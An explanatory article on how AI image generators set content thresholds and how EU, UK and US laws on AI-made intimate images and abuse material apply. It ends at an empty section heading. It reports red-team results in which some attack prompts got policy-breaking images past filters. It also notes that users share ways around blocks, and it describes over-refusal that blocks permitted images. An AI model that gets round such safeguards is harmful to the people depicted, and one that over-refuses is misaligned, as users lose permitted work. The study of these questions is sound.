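# How limits on AI-generated images vary by country, age, platform and artistic context

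## What is a content threshold in an image generator?

An AI image generator is a program that makes pictures from a written description, an uploaded photograph, or both. People use these programs through chat assistants like ChatGPT, phone apps, design software, and APIs, which let one company's software use another company's model. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

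A content threshold is the line between what an image generator makes or shows and what it blocks, under the rule that applies to a given request. The provider writes a policy with rules on which images to allow, and builds software to apply it to each request. The rule can differ between requests. For example, a provider may allow a picture of a naked torso in a program for medical students but block the same picture in an app for ten-year-olds.

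### From a prompt to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a very large collection of captioned pictures and adjust the model until it can predict the noise well enough to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over some tens of steps. A text encoder, which is a separate network, converts the prompt into lists of numbers that steer the result. Other generators build a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence word by word. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator built into the GPT-4o chat model so that it could use what the chat model had already learned.

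Software also converts an uploaded photograph into numbers, and the model works from those numbers and the prompt together. A diffusion model can add noise to the photograph and then remove it, guided by the prompt. The more noise it adds, the less the result resembles the original, until only the rough layout remains. If the user marks one area, the model can redraw only that area. The output can therefore keep a real person's face while changing the clothes, the pose or the room.

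### Where a provider can impose a limit

Developers can first set a limit when they choose the pictures to train a model on, because a model usually generates a kind of picture badly if its training data included none. Runway, which makes image and video generators, screens its training data to keep out sexual content of adults as well as of minors, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Excluding the adult material is a sensible precaution, since a generator could combine what it learned from that material with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children. But a limit in the training data applies to everyone who uses the model, so the provider cannot lift it for a hospital while keeping it for a school.

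Once the model is running, the provider can check the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for the model that preceded Images 2.6, describes a language model that compares each request with the policy before the image model receives it. A separate monitor then examines the text and any uploaded pictures, both individually and together. Checking them together matters for edits, because a harmless instruction and a harmless picture can combine into a harmful request. "Take off the coat and everything under it" is harmless when the photograph shows a shop dummy, but with a holiday photograph of a colleague it becomes a request for a nude image of a real person.

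Developers may also train the model itself to refuse some requests. Users often cannot tell such a refusal from a block by a filter. Google warns customers of Vertex AI, its cloud service for AI models, that the model may refuse an unsafe request or the system may block the prompt or the result.

In the output check, a classifier (a model that sorts its inputs into categories) examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Only this check can catch a forbidden picture that came from an innocent prompt. Stopping a request this late is wasteful, however, because the provider has already paid for the computing.

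Account rules apply to the user rather than the image. In November 2026, OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT for people who look for child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

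How much each layer contributes depends on the subject. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. With one of the two models in that release, 77.0 percent of the prompts led to a harmless image, the filters blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent produced a violating image that a user would have seen. Without any block, 87.7 percent of the prompts for hateful imagery led to harmless images, compared with only 10.4 percent of those for sexual imagery. The filters blocked 89.1 percent of the sexual prompts, so their settings largely determine which sexual images users get. These percentages come from deliberate attacks, scored automatically, and don't measure how often ordinary use produces violating images.

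Each extra layer of safeguards also blocks some requests that the policy allows, which is called over-refusal. In its 2025 tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI replayed thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. With prompt and output blocking alone, 4.5 percent of cases ended in an image that broke the policy. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse, that fell to 2.9 percent, but over-refusal rose from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. Whether this was a good tradeoff depends on what the additional prevented images would have shown, which can't be determined from these totals.

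### The threshold as a cut-off

Many filters work with scores. A classifier examines a prompt or a picture and returns a number for each category, such as violence or sexual content. A higher number means that the input looks more like the examples its developers labelled as violations. The simplest content threshold is then a rule of this form:

*Block the request if the score for any category exceeds the cut-off for that category.*

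The filter blocks input $x$ if its score $s_c(x)$ exceeds the cut-off $t_c$ for at least one category $c$. A provider can store several values of $t_c$ and choose among them based on the user's country, age, product and purpose.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier of this type, which returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category. The cut-off for a flag can be below 0.5. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that the classifier had flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. The developer wanted to publish harmless pictures that might include a skull, a weapon or some revealing clothing, and asked whether to add logic on top of the flags. Developers can do so using the scores, and some providers also offer a choice of strictness, as Google's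 *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes for the older Imagen models.

A stricter cut-off blocks more requests that break the rule, but also more harmless ones. In an invented example, a tool receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 break the rule and 950 are harmless. A lenient cut-off blocks 40 of the 50 and 10 harmless requests, while a strict one blocks 48 of the 50 and 95 harmless requests.

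| Invented example | Lenient cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking requests caught, of 50 | 40 | 48 |
| Harmless requests blocked, of 950 | 10 | 95 |
| Precision | 40 / 50 = 0.80 | 48 / 143 = 0.34 |
| Recall | 40 / 50 = 0.80 | 48 / 50 = 0.96 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Over-refusal | 10 / 950 = 1.1% | 95 / 950 = 10% |

Precision is the share of blocked requests that broke the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking requests that the filter blocked. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and is low if either one is low. Researchers prefer F1 to plain accuracy here because a filter that blocked nothing would classify 950 of the 1,000 requests correctly, more than the strict cut-off's 903.

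The lenient cut-off has a much higher F1 score, but a provider may still have reason to use the strict one. The strict cut-off catches 8 more violations and blocks 85 more harmless requests, so it is the better choice if one missed violation does more harm than about eleven wrongful blocks. There is no reason for all categories to share a cut-off, since nearly everyone would accept that many wrongful blocks to catch one request for sexual images of children, while few would accept them for cartoon gore.

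Precision also depends on how often users' requests break the rule. Suppose the same filter, with the lenient cut-off, moves to an app where only 5 requests in 1,000 do. It catches 4 of them and still blocks about 10 harmless ones, so precision drops from 0.80 to 0.28. A provider that tunes a cut-off in one product can't assume it will be as precise in another.

Moving the cut-off trades false alarms against missed images, but a better classifier can reduce both. OpenAI released a new classifier for child sexual abuse material in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the company estimates that it would flag 48 percent fewer uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. To compare classifiers without choosing a cut-off, engineers plot precision against recall for every possible value and measure the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect.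 For text, OpenAI reports 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, so any cut-off for harassment will probably produce many more mistakes.

### Why moving the cut-off does not change the rule

Suppose a hospital wants a training tool that allows medical nudity and blocks all other nudity, but it can filter pictures only by a classifier's nudity score. In this invented example, a photograph of a breast examination scores 0.92 because it shows a lot of bare skin, and an erotic photograph with a sheet over part of the body scores 0.75. A cut-off below 0.75 blocks both photographs, and a cut-off at 0.92 or above allows both. A cut-off in between blocks the examination and allows the erotic photograph, which is the opposite of what the hospital wants.

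The nudity classifier's scores are right, because both pictures show nudity and the examination picture shows more of it. But the hospital's rule depends on the medical setting, which the score does not measure, so more training data for the classifier would not help.

When a provider lowers a cut-off, the filter blocks everything it blocked before and more. One score can therefore serve two policies only if the stricter policy blocks everything that the looser one blocks. Allowing teenagers to see less gore than adults may well fit that pattern. But no single score can rank images in an order that suits both a medical tool that allows clinical close-ups and blocks erotic art and an art app that does the opposite, because each allows something that the other blocks.

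One option is to write the exception into the category itself. OpenAI defines its "sexual" category as content meant to arouse, and excludes sex education and wellness. This changes the rule and suits many developers, but the exception is now built into the classifier. Lowering the cut-off does little for a developer who wants to keep sex education out of an app for small children, because the classifier is supposed to give such material a low score. A cut-off low enough to block it would also block a lot of other content.

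The other way is to supply the policy along with the picture. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *PolicyShiftGuard*, a paper on guardrails, the separate models or filters that check prompts or images against a policy. They argue that the pixels alone cannot settle whether an image is acceptable, because that depends on how the image relates to the policy in force. To build their test cases, they had several models record facts about each picture, such as which body parts it shows and whether there is a medical context. A written rule then turned those facts into "block" or "pass". A medical policy blocks exposed nudity unless the context is medical or educational, while a strict family policy blocks it regardless. The same facts about the breast examination therefore give "pass" under the medical policy and "block" under the family policy.

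A policy-conditioned guardrail reads the current policy along with the image and judges the image by that policy. OpenAI released models of this kind for text in October 2025 under the name gpt-oss-safeguard. A provider can change the rule by editing a document instead of training a new classifier for every exception. This works only if the guardrail's verdicts change with the policy, and most of the image guardrails that Song and colleagues tested did badly at this.

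A filter can get only some of the relevant context from the image itself. The image may show a medical setting, but it cannot show whether the person shown agreed to the image or whether the user is an adult. The provider has to get those facts from the account, the product or what the user says, and the filter's decision can be no more reliable than that information.

### Fixed limits and limits that vary

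A fixed limit is one that a provider applies to everyone, in every place and product. The clearest case is the ban on sexual images of children, which are illegal to possess in most of the world and which no product or purpose makes acceptable. Google forbids all users of image generation on Vertex AI from using it for child sexual abuse. It also forbids them from generating sexually explicit content, which adults in many countries can legally make. A fixed limit can therefore be a company's own choice, and another provider may allow the same content in some of its products.

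Even a fixed rule has to be enforced through detection, which again requires a cut-off. OpenAI uses hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse material. A newly generated picture usually has no fingerprint on file, so detecting abusive AI images depends largely on classifiers that estimate whether unfamiliar material is abusive. But OpenAI's free moderation model scores sexual content involving minors in text only, so a developer who relied on it alone would have no image score for the category where a miss matters most. The November 2026 classifier fills that gap for organisations that OpenAI has vetted. Newsroom America reports that in early trials, reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image and video models, confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Even a high-confidence flag therefore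 needs a human check before anyone accuses a user of a crime.

A single cut-off does not protect everyone equally. OpenAI published its new classifier's results by race, and Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) drew attention to the gap in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The main signal caught about 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other groups. If the test images resemble real ones, the same cut-off misses a larger share of abuse images of Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the figures, since providers need error rates like these to decide where to put a cut-off and when to bring in human reviewers. Other makers of such classifiers publish no comparable documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether their classifiers do better.

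Most other limits vary with place, age, product and purpose. Place matters because laws and customs differ. One country may ban a political symbol that its neighbour permits, but permit a religious caricature that the neighbour bans. Neither is stricter overall, so a provider that serves both needs different rules for each country, rather than one cut-off set at two levels.

Age limits are more often a matter of degree. A provider that knows a user's age can set a lower threshold for violence for a fifteen-year-old than for an adult. Some age limits still need a new rule, because a twelve-year-old should be able to see a lesson on puberty even where the provider blocks other nudity for children.

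"Product" means the app, API or partner software through which a request arrives. The same model may serve a toy company and a film studio, and the provider can apply a different policy to each because it knows which customer sent the request.

Purpose is what the image is for, such as medicine, art, satire or news. It is the hardest of the four to establish, because a provider often has little evidence beyond the prompt and the user's word. Someone who wants an erotic picture can claim to be a medical student. If the provider's filter accepts such claims, anyone can get around its limit on nudity by making one, but if it ignores them all, it will block real medical students.

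## What do the new laws on AI-made sexual images require, and of whom?

The EU, Britain and the United States now have laws restricting realistic sexual images of real people who did not agree to them. In the EU, a company may not offer an AI system that makes such images unless the system has adequate safeguards. Britain has made it a crime to make or supply certain tools. The main US federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, covers the publication and removal of images, not the tools used to make them.

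All three target the same abuse, and their differences do little to help someone who posts a fake nude of a colleague. They matter much more to a company whose ordinary photo editor sometimes fails to block a forbidden image.

### Which images does the EU ban cover?

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, lists practices that are banned outright, such as social scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to this list point (ba), on non-consensual intimate images of real people, and point (bb), on child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover putting a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not building it, so a laboratory can develop a model that is technically able to draw naked bodies.

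Much of the detail is in recital 12 of the Regulation. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties by themselves.

Point (ba) applies only to realistic pictures, video or audio. Under the recital, the person's face, voice or body must be realistic, but the scene can be absurd, so a lifelike nude of a colleague on the moon counts. The body need not match the colleague's real one. This matters because an image generator has to invent whatever the clothes were hiding. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban.

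The person must be identifiable, so this rule does not prohibit a nude of someone who does not exist. A filter cannot always reliably distinguish real people from invented ones. An uploaded photograph strongly suggests a real person, but a detailed description of a face without a name could fit either.

The image must also show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. EU lawmakers list the intimate parts as the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, bare buttocks and bare female breasts or nipples. Point (ba) therefore doesn't cover a realistic picture of a colleague in underwear that hides all of these, however humiliating, unless it shows sexually explicit activity. Many people would still want a provider to block that picture, but the provider would be doing so under its own policy or another law.

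Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular generation or edit. A woman who agreed to a beach photograph, for example, has not consented to an edit that makes her appear naked. Some services are designed to make intimate images lawfully, for instance for adult performers who want pictures of themselves. Under Recital 12, such a service should reach its customers in a way that lets it reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Having the user tick a box that says "I have permission" is probably not enough, because the person in the picture never sees the box.

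Before the law passed, an interviewee named Semenzin argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* that whoever creates or shares the image should have to prove consent, since a victim can hardly prove that she never gave it. Recital 12 partly takes this approach for services built to make intimate images, but it does not settle who must prove consent in a dispute between a victim and an individual user.

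Some edits of existing intimate pictures are allowed. A tool can brighten a nude photograph, add a heading or change the background, but it falls under the ban if it exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity shown. Photo apps therefore do not need proof of consent for edits such as adjusting the contrast.

### When does a provider break the EU ban?

A provider breaks the ban if its system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. A clear example is a "nudifier", an app that its seller advertises as a way to undress people.

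A general system can break the ban too, but only if it meets two conditions. The forbidden output must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the way the system works, without significant technical modification, and the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) presents missing safeguards as a separate ground for the ban, but the Article joins the two conditions with "and". A provider therefore complies if it has adequate safeguards, even if its model could produce nudes, and it needs no special safeguards if its system could not foreseeably produce them.

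Foreseeability depends on the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and features. A provider would probably struggle to deny foreseeability for an editor that accepts photographs of people and can redraw any part of them. "Reproducible" is less clear, because neither the Article nor the recital defines it. The word presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again, but regulators or courts will have to decide whether it also excludes one that a user gets once in fifty tries.

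Who is responsible for a workaround depends on the wording about technical modification. Retraining a model on pornography is a significant modification, but rewording a prompt is not. Under recital 12, providers should take such foreseeable circumvention into account, so a provider cannot excuse itself because the user had to phrase the request cleverly.

Open models are harder to regulate because anyone can download and alter them. According to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a German guide to the ban, a person who deliberately removes such a model's safeguards is treated as having made a new system and is liable for it.

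### What counts as an adequate safeguard?

Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden output and correct misuse the provider observes or hears about. Recital 12 lists examples, including cleaning the training data, filtering outputs, and giving people a way to report misuse and have the provider act on it. Providers do not have to use every measure on the list, but the measures they use must be reasonable for the specific system.

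The European Union's lawmakers also say that, to be adequate, measures must be in line with the state of the art and must demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The "state of the art" will change, so a filter that was good enough in 2026 may be inadequate in 2028 if competitors have something much better. "Demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs test results, not just a policy page promising to block nudity.

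"Sufficiently reduce" in the recital allows for some failures, while "reliably prevent" in the Article sounds stricter. The recital is probably the better guide to what lawmakers meant, since they knew that filters make mistakes and that requiring perfect ones would have banned nearly every capable image editor. But neither text gives an acceptable failure rate, so a provider that stops 98 percent of attempts can't tell from them whether that is enough.

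The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect. They explain how the bans apply, and anyone can comment on them until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The guidelines could still change, and even the final version would not bind the EU's courts. For now, providers have to defend their safeguards under the wording of the Article and recital 12.

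### What about the people who use the system?

The ban on use applies to deployers, and only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. If a travel agency edits holiday photographs with a tool that has no safeguards, the tool's provider may be breaking the law, but the agency is not, even if the tool once produces a nude by accident. If an employee sets out to make a nude from a customer's photograph for the agency's marketing, the agency may be violating the ban, even if the employee had to trick a tool with strong safeguards.

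The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph is therefore not a deployer, and Article 5 does not apply to him. He may well be committing a crime under national law, which the Act leaves in place, along with a victim's national remedies for violations of privacy and image rights. But those laws differ between member states, while the rule for companies is the same across the EU.

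### Child sexual abuse material and the "without right" defence

Unlike point (ba), point (bb) applies regardless of consent. It refers to the definitions in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse and covers wholly synthetic images, so a provider cannot argue that no real child was involved. The conditions for providers and deployers are the same as for point (ba), including the one about safeguards.

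The exception covers cases where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The phrase comes from the 2011 directive, which makes it an offence to produce or possess such material "without right" but lets member states decide that some people do have a right. Recital 13 gives the examples of police who need the material for an investigation and testers who check whether a system complies with the ban. Radel-Cormann notes that member states can also provide a defence for medical or scientific purposes.

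This complicates safety testing, because showing that a system will not produce abuse images requires someone to try to make it produce them, and a successful attempt creates illegal material. The European Union's lawmakers clearly wanted such tests to be possible, but the legal defence for testers depends on national law, so a company with testers in two member states needs to check the law in both.

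### Fines and enforcement in the EU

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, and small and medium-sized firms face the lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, while a start-up that earns €1 million a year from undressing people in photographs could be fined up to €70,000, less than one month's revenue. For such a start-up, an order to leave the market is probably a bigger threat than the fine.

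National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into the largest platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. National authorities will supervise most independent nudifiers. In Germany, the responsible authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work on the AI Act, according to Köver. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court.

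Many nudifiers operate from outside the EU and may ignore these rules. The European Commission has started with the companies that lead users to them. On the first day of the ban, it used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. These requests are not findings of wrongdoing, but if they lead both app stores to remove an app, it loses most of its casual users, even if its owner is outside the EU.

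### The British offences

Britain uses criminal law against makers of nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October 2026, guides police on the new offences in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A "purported" intimate image is a fake one. The guidance is non-statutory, so it helps police apply the offences but does not change them.

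A regulator applying a product rule such as Article 5 examines a system and the quality of its safeguards, but a prosecutor has to prove a case against a particular person or company to the criminal standard. The outcome of a prosecution depends on how the offence defines a generator, what the maker had to know or intend, and which defences are available. These questions should rarely be difficult for an app sold as a way to undress women. They are much harder for a general-purpose editor, whose maker can say that it built the tool for something else and tried to stop the abuse.

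Criminal liability may also deter the owner of a small nudifier who would treat a capped fine as a business expense. But a prosecution requires a defendant whom the police can identify and bring to court, while a product regulator can at least try to cut off access to a nudifier without finding its owner.

Other British offences apply to users. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, and sharing one was already a crime. A British user who makes such an image can therefore be guilty even if they never share it, while the EU's AI Act leaves the same conduct to national law.

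### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", which are images that were made with AI or other software and that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real photographs. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors also have to prove that the publication was meant to cause harm or did cause it, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

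The Act's other half applies to platforms, mainly websites and apps where users post their own material. Since May 2026, they have had to offer a way to request removal. After a valid request from the person shown, a platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part.

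The Act does not require the company that built the image generator to prevent anything. It also does not cover someone who makes a fake nude of an adult but never posts it or threatens to. State laws can go further, and Minnesota's HF 1606 targets nudification technology itself.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, note that new rules in both the US and the UK require removal of sexual deepfakes within 48 hours. The EU sets no fixed deadline in the Digital Services Act, its data protection law or the changes to the AI Act. Article 5 does not speed up removal for EU victims whose images are already online.

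### One image editor under three laws

Suppose a company offers a general photo editor in all three places. Its terms forbid nude images of real people, and its filters stop 98 of every 100 attempts to undress someone in a photograph, but the other two attempts produce a realistic nude.

Under the EU ban, the company did not intend this output, but the output is foreseeable, because undressing photographs is a well-known misuse of editors. Whether it is reproducible depends a lot on what happens after a block. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of getting through, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

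$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.02$, a user who can try 50 times has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company suspends the account after five blocked attempts, the chance drops to about 10 percent with the same filter. Users learn from each failure and tell one another what worked, so real attempts are not independent, and the true figure for a persistent user may well be higher.

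A regulator would therefore need more than the 98 percent figure. If comparable editors stop 99.9 percent, this one is behind the state of the art. If the company learned in March that a certain phrase gets past its filter and the phrase still works in June, it has failed to correct reported misuse, however good its average is. A company that limits repeated attempts, fixes known gaps quickly and can show its test results has a good case that its safeguards are adequate.

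Under the British tool offences, a court first has to decide whether a general editor is the kind of generator the offences cover, and the percentage might not matter even then. If the offences cover only tools made for producing fake intimate images, the company is not liable under them, even with a mediocre filter. If they cover any tool capable of producing such images, the company would need to rely on the mental element or a defence, and its efforts to block abuse would be its main evidence.

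Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the company is not liable for the two images that got through, and would not be if all 100 had. But if it also runs a public gallery where users post their results, it may count as a platform with a duty to remove images within 48 hours.

| | EU | UK | US (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that offers the editor | Liable if its safeguards are inadequate | Depends on whether the editor counts as a generator under the tool offences | No duty to prevent the image |
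| Private user who makes the image and keeps it | Outside the AI Act; national law may apply | Can be guilty of creating it | Outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act if the image shows an adult |
| Private user who posts it | Outside the AI Act; national law may apply | Can be guilty of sharing it | Can be guilty of publishing it |
| Platform that hosts it | No fixed removal deadline | 48 hours | 48 hours after a valid request |

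A company that wants to offer the same editor in the EU, Britain and the US would have to build it to the EU standard, or to the British one if courts interpret the tool offences broadly. It could instead offer a weaker filter in the US, which federal law would not prohibit.

### Should a provider be liable if no safeguard is certain to work?

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, raised this problem while the EU was still negotiating. Its policy brief *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) argues that it is virtually impossible to guarantee that nobody will get around a safeguard. Users trade new methods in online forums, and a provider cannot anticipate all of them. If the law held providers liable for every conceivable misuse, no provider could comply. AlgorithmWatch is especially concerned about open-source developers, who have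 less money for lawyers than the large companies and no control over a model once people have downloaded it.

Recent experience supports the factual part of this. Köver reports that OpenAI and Google block prompts for nude or sexual images of a person, but that people can get around those blocks too. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5, about one in a hundred deliberate attacks produced an image that broke the company's rules. Both companies have far more resources than a typical open-source project.

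Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann still support the ban. They want it to cover systems that lack adequate safeguards, but not those whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort. They also want whoever removes a safeguard to be held responsible for the result. The final text is close to this, with one difference that matters to providers. AlgorithmWatch also asked for mandatory consent whenever a tool creates content showing a real person, with exceptions for art and satire, but lawmakers required consent only for intimate images.

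One argument for holding providers liable, even though safeguards are imperfect, is that removal works poorly because it starts after the image exists, and usually after other people have seen it. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, quotes Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the law, as saying that victims were for too long "left to seek a remedy" and that the ban stops the abuse "at source". Shultz and colleagues add that victims have to find and report the images themselves, and that the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small sites, often offshore.

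They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. But only eight members appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Many of the other cases were search results that led to no findable image, or "gateway" pages that put a politician's portrait next to a link to a nudification tool. The gateway pages are still good evidence for regulating tools, since they contain no fake image yet to take down.

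A provider is also in a better position than anyone else, including the victim, to prevent the image. It sees the request before the picture exists, it can stop an account after repeated attempts, and fixing its filter once protects everyone whose photograph a user might upload. Without liability, a stricter filter would require more computing and annoy the provider's customers, while the harm from a weak filter would fall on strangers.

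Under the rule that the EU adopted, a provider must do what a competent provider would do. Courts hold doctors and engineers to similar standards, under which a patient's death or a bridge's failure is not enough to prove fault. The objection that no safeguard is perfect is therefore a weak argument against the EU rule, though it is a strong one against strict liability, under which a single bad image would be enough for a fine.

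The vagueness of "adequate" is a more serious problem. If a provider faces a fine of 7 percent of its turnover and does not know what failure rate a regulator will accept, it has good reason to set its cut-off very strictly. It would then also block breast cancer leaflets and life drawings, which the ban was never meant to cover, and it would not be fined for doing so. Guidelines that described acceptable tests would reduce the problem, although providers might stop improving once they reached a published pass mark.

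Even a clear standard would leave a gap for open models. The European Union's lawmakers say corrective measures should be reasonable given how a provider released its system, and they mention open-source releases. A company that runs its editor on its own servers can close a loophole for every user at once. A developer who has published model weights can release a safer version, but the old copies will keep working. Anyone who strips the safeguards from one of those copies is liable, but an authority would have to identify them to enforce this.

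## Which other images are allowed in one country and banned in another?

Most countries that restrict fake nudes of real people do so to protect the person shown. They agree much less about images that show nobody real, or that offend a government or a faith. A cartoon of Thailand's king can lead to a prison sentence there but is ordinary satire in the United States.

Some laws punish a person for making or keeping an image, but many punish only sharing it. Someone who runs a model on a laptop can make an image without sharing it. An online generator sends each image to its user, and a court might treat that as distribution by the company. Most of the statutes below are older than image generators, so courts have rarely had to decide whether it is.

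### Explicit images of invented adults

In the United States, the First Amendment protects explicit images of adults unless they are obscene. Under the Supreme Court's 1973 Miller test, an image is obscene only if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying community standards, must find that the image as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex. The image must also show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Because community standards differ, an image might be obscene in one place and lawful in another.

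Britain allows most explicit images of adults but makes it a crime to possess some kinds. The extreme pornography offence in the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 covers images "produced by any means" in which the people look real, so it includes realistic AI pictures. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), lists new crimes of possessing or publishing pornography that shows strangulation, some kinds of sex between relatives, or adults pretending to be under 16. These crimes probably cover realistic AI pictures too. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June 2026 as the Act's start date, but the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marks some provisions as not yet in force, so providers must check each offence's start date.

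Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime to distribute or publicly display obscene images, or to keep them for sale. In practice the authorities treat uncovered genitals as obscene, and commercial publishers blur them. A provider could therefore blur the genitals in pictures for Japanese adults instead of refusing the request. The Article does not cover someone who makes an uncensored picture at home and keeps it.

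India's Information Technology Act makes it a crime to publish or transmit sexually explicit material, but not to make it for oneself. According to the law firm Freshfields, amended rules in force since 20 February 2026 also require companies whose tools can create realistic synthetic media to take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making obscene or sexually explicit content. An Indian adult may therefore commit no crime by making such a picture in private, even though the company providing the online tool must try to prevent it. This duty doesn't cover cartoons, because the rules define synthetic media as material that looks real, but posting an explicit cartoon can still be a crime under the Act. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also forbid public services from generating obscene content.

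### Drawn and invented minors

Nearly all countries ban sexual images of real children, but they differ on drawings and wholly computer-generated images. The main question is whether the law should ban only images whose making harms a child, or also ban images because of what they show.

The US Supreme Court has mostly taken the narrower view. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it let states ban child abuse images even when they are not obscene, because making them harms a child and circulating them prolongs the harm. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on computer-made images that involved no child. Congress then passed a law against obscene images of minors, including drawings and cartoons. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied that law to anime in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity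 whether the children are real or fictional.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish a person merely for possessing obscene material at home. The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied this rule to AI images on 25 August 2026 in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), published by law.co. Prosecutors alleged that Anderegg had used Stable Diffusion, an image model, on his laptop to make realistic sexual images of children, but they conceded that the images showed no actual child.

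The government argued, among other things, that offenders could use such images to groom children, and that realistic fakes make real victims harder to identify. The second argument has become stronger since 2002, when people could usually tell computer images from photographs. The judges had "some concerns" about applying the old distinctions to modern generators, but held that the Supreme Court had already rejected these arguments and that only it could reverse that decision.

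Despite the ruling, Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. An American who generates an obscene picture of an invented child at home may therefore have a right to keep it but still be prosecuted for making it. The ruling also does not cover altered photographs of real children, which the Supreme Court treated separately in 2002, and it binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

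British law covers private creation more clearly. It treats a computer-made indecent image of a child that looks like a photograph much like a real photograph, so making one is a crime even if nobody else sees it. Possessing a drawing of a child can also be a crime if it is pornographic, grossly offensive and sexually explicit in ways that the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 lists. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also bans AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material.

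Section 184b of Germany's Criminal Code punishes distributing child pornography even if it is obviously fictional, but punishes possession only if the image shows a real or realistic event. Japan's child pornography law covers real children but not purely fictional manga characters, although Article 175 of its Penal Code still bans distributing obscene drawings.

These differences matter less to a large provider than to an individual artist, since the provider can block all such images everywhere. It would then block some manga that is legal in Japan, but it would not have to judge whether a picture is realistic enough to be a crime in Germany or Britain.

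### Insults to rulers, religions and nations

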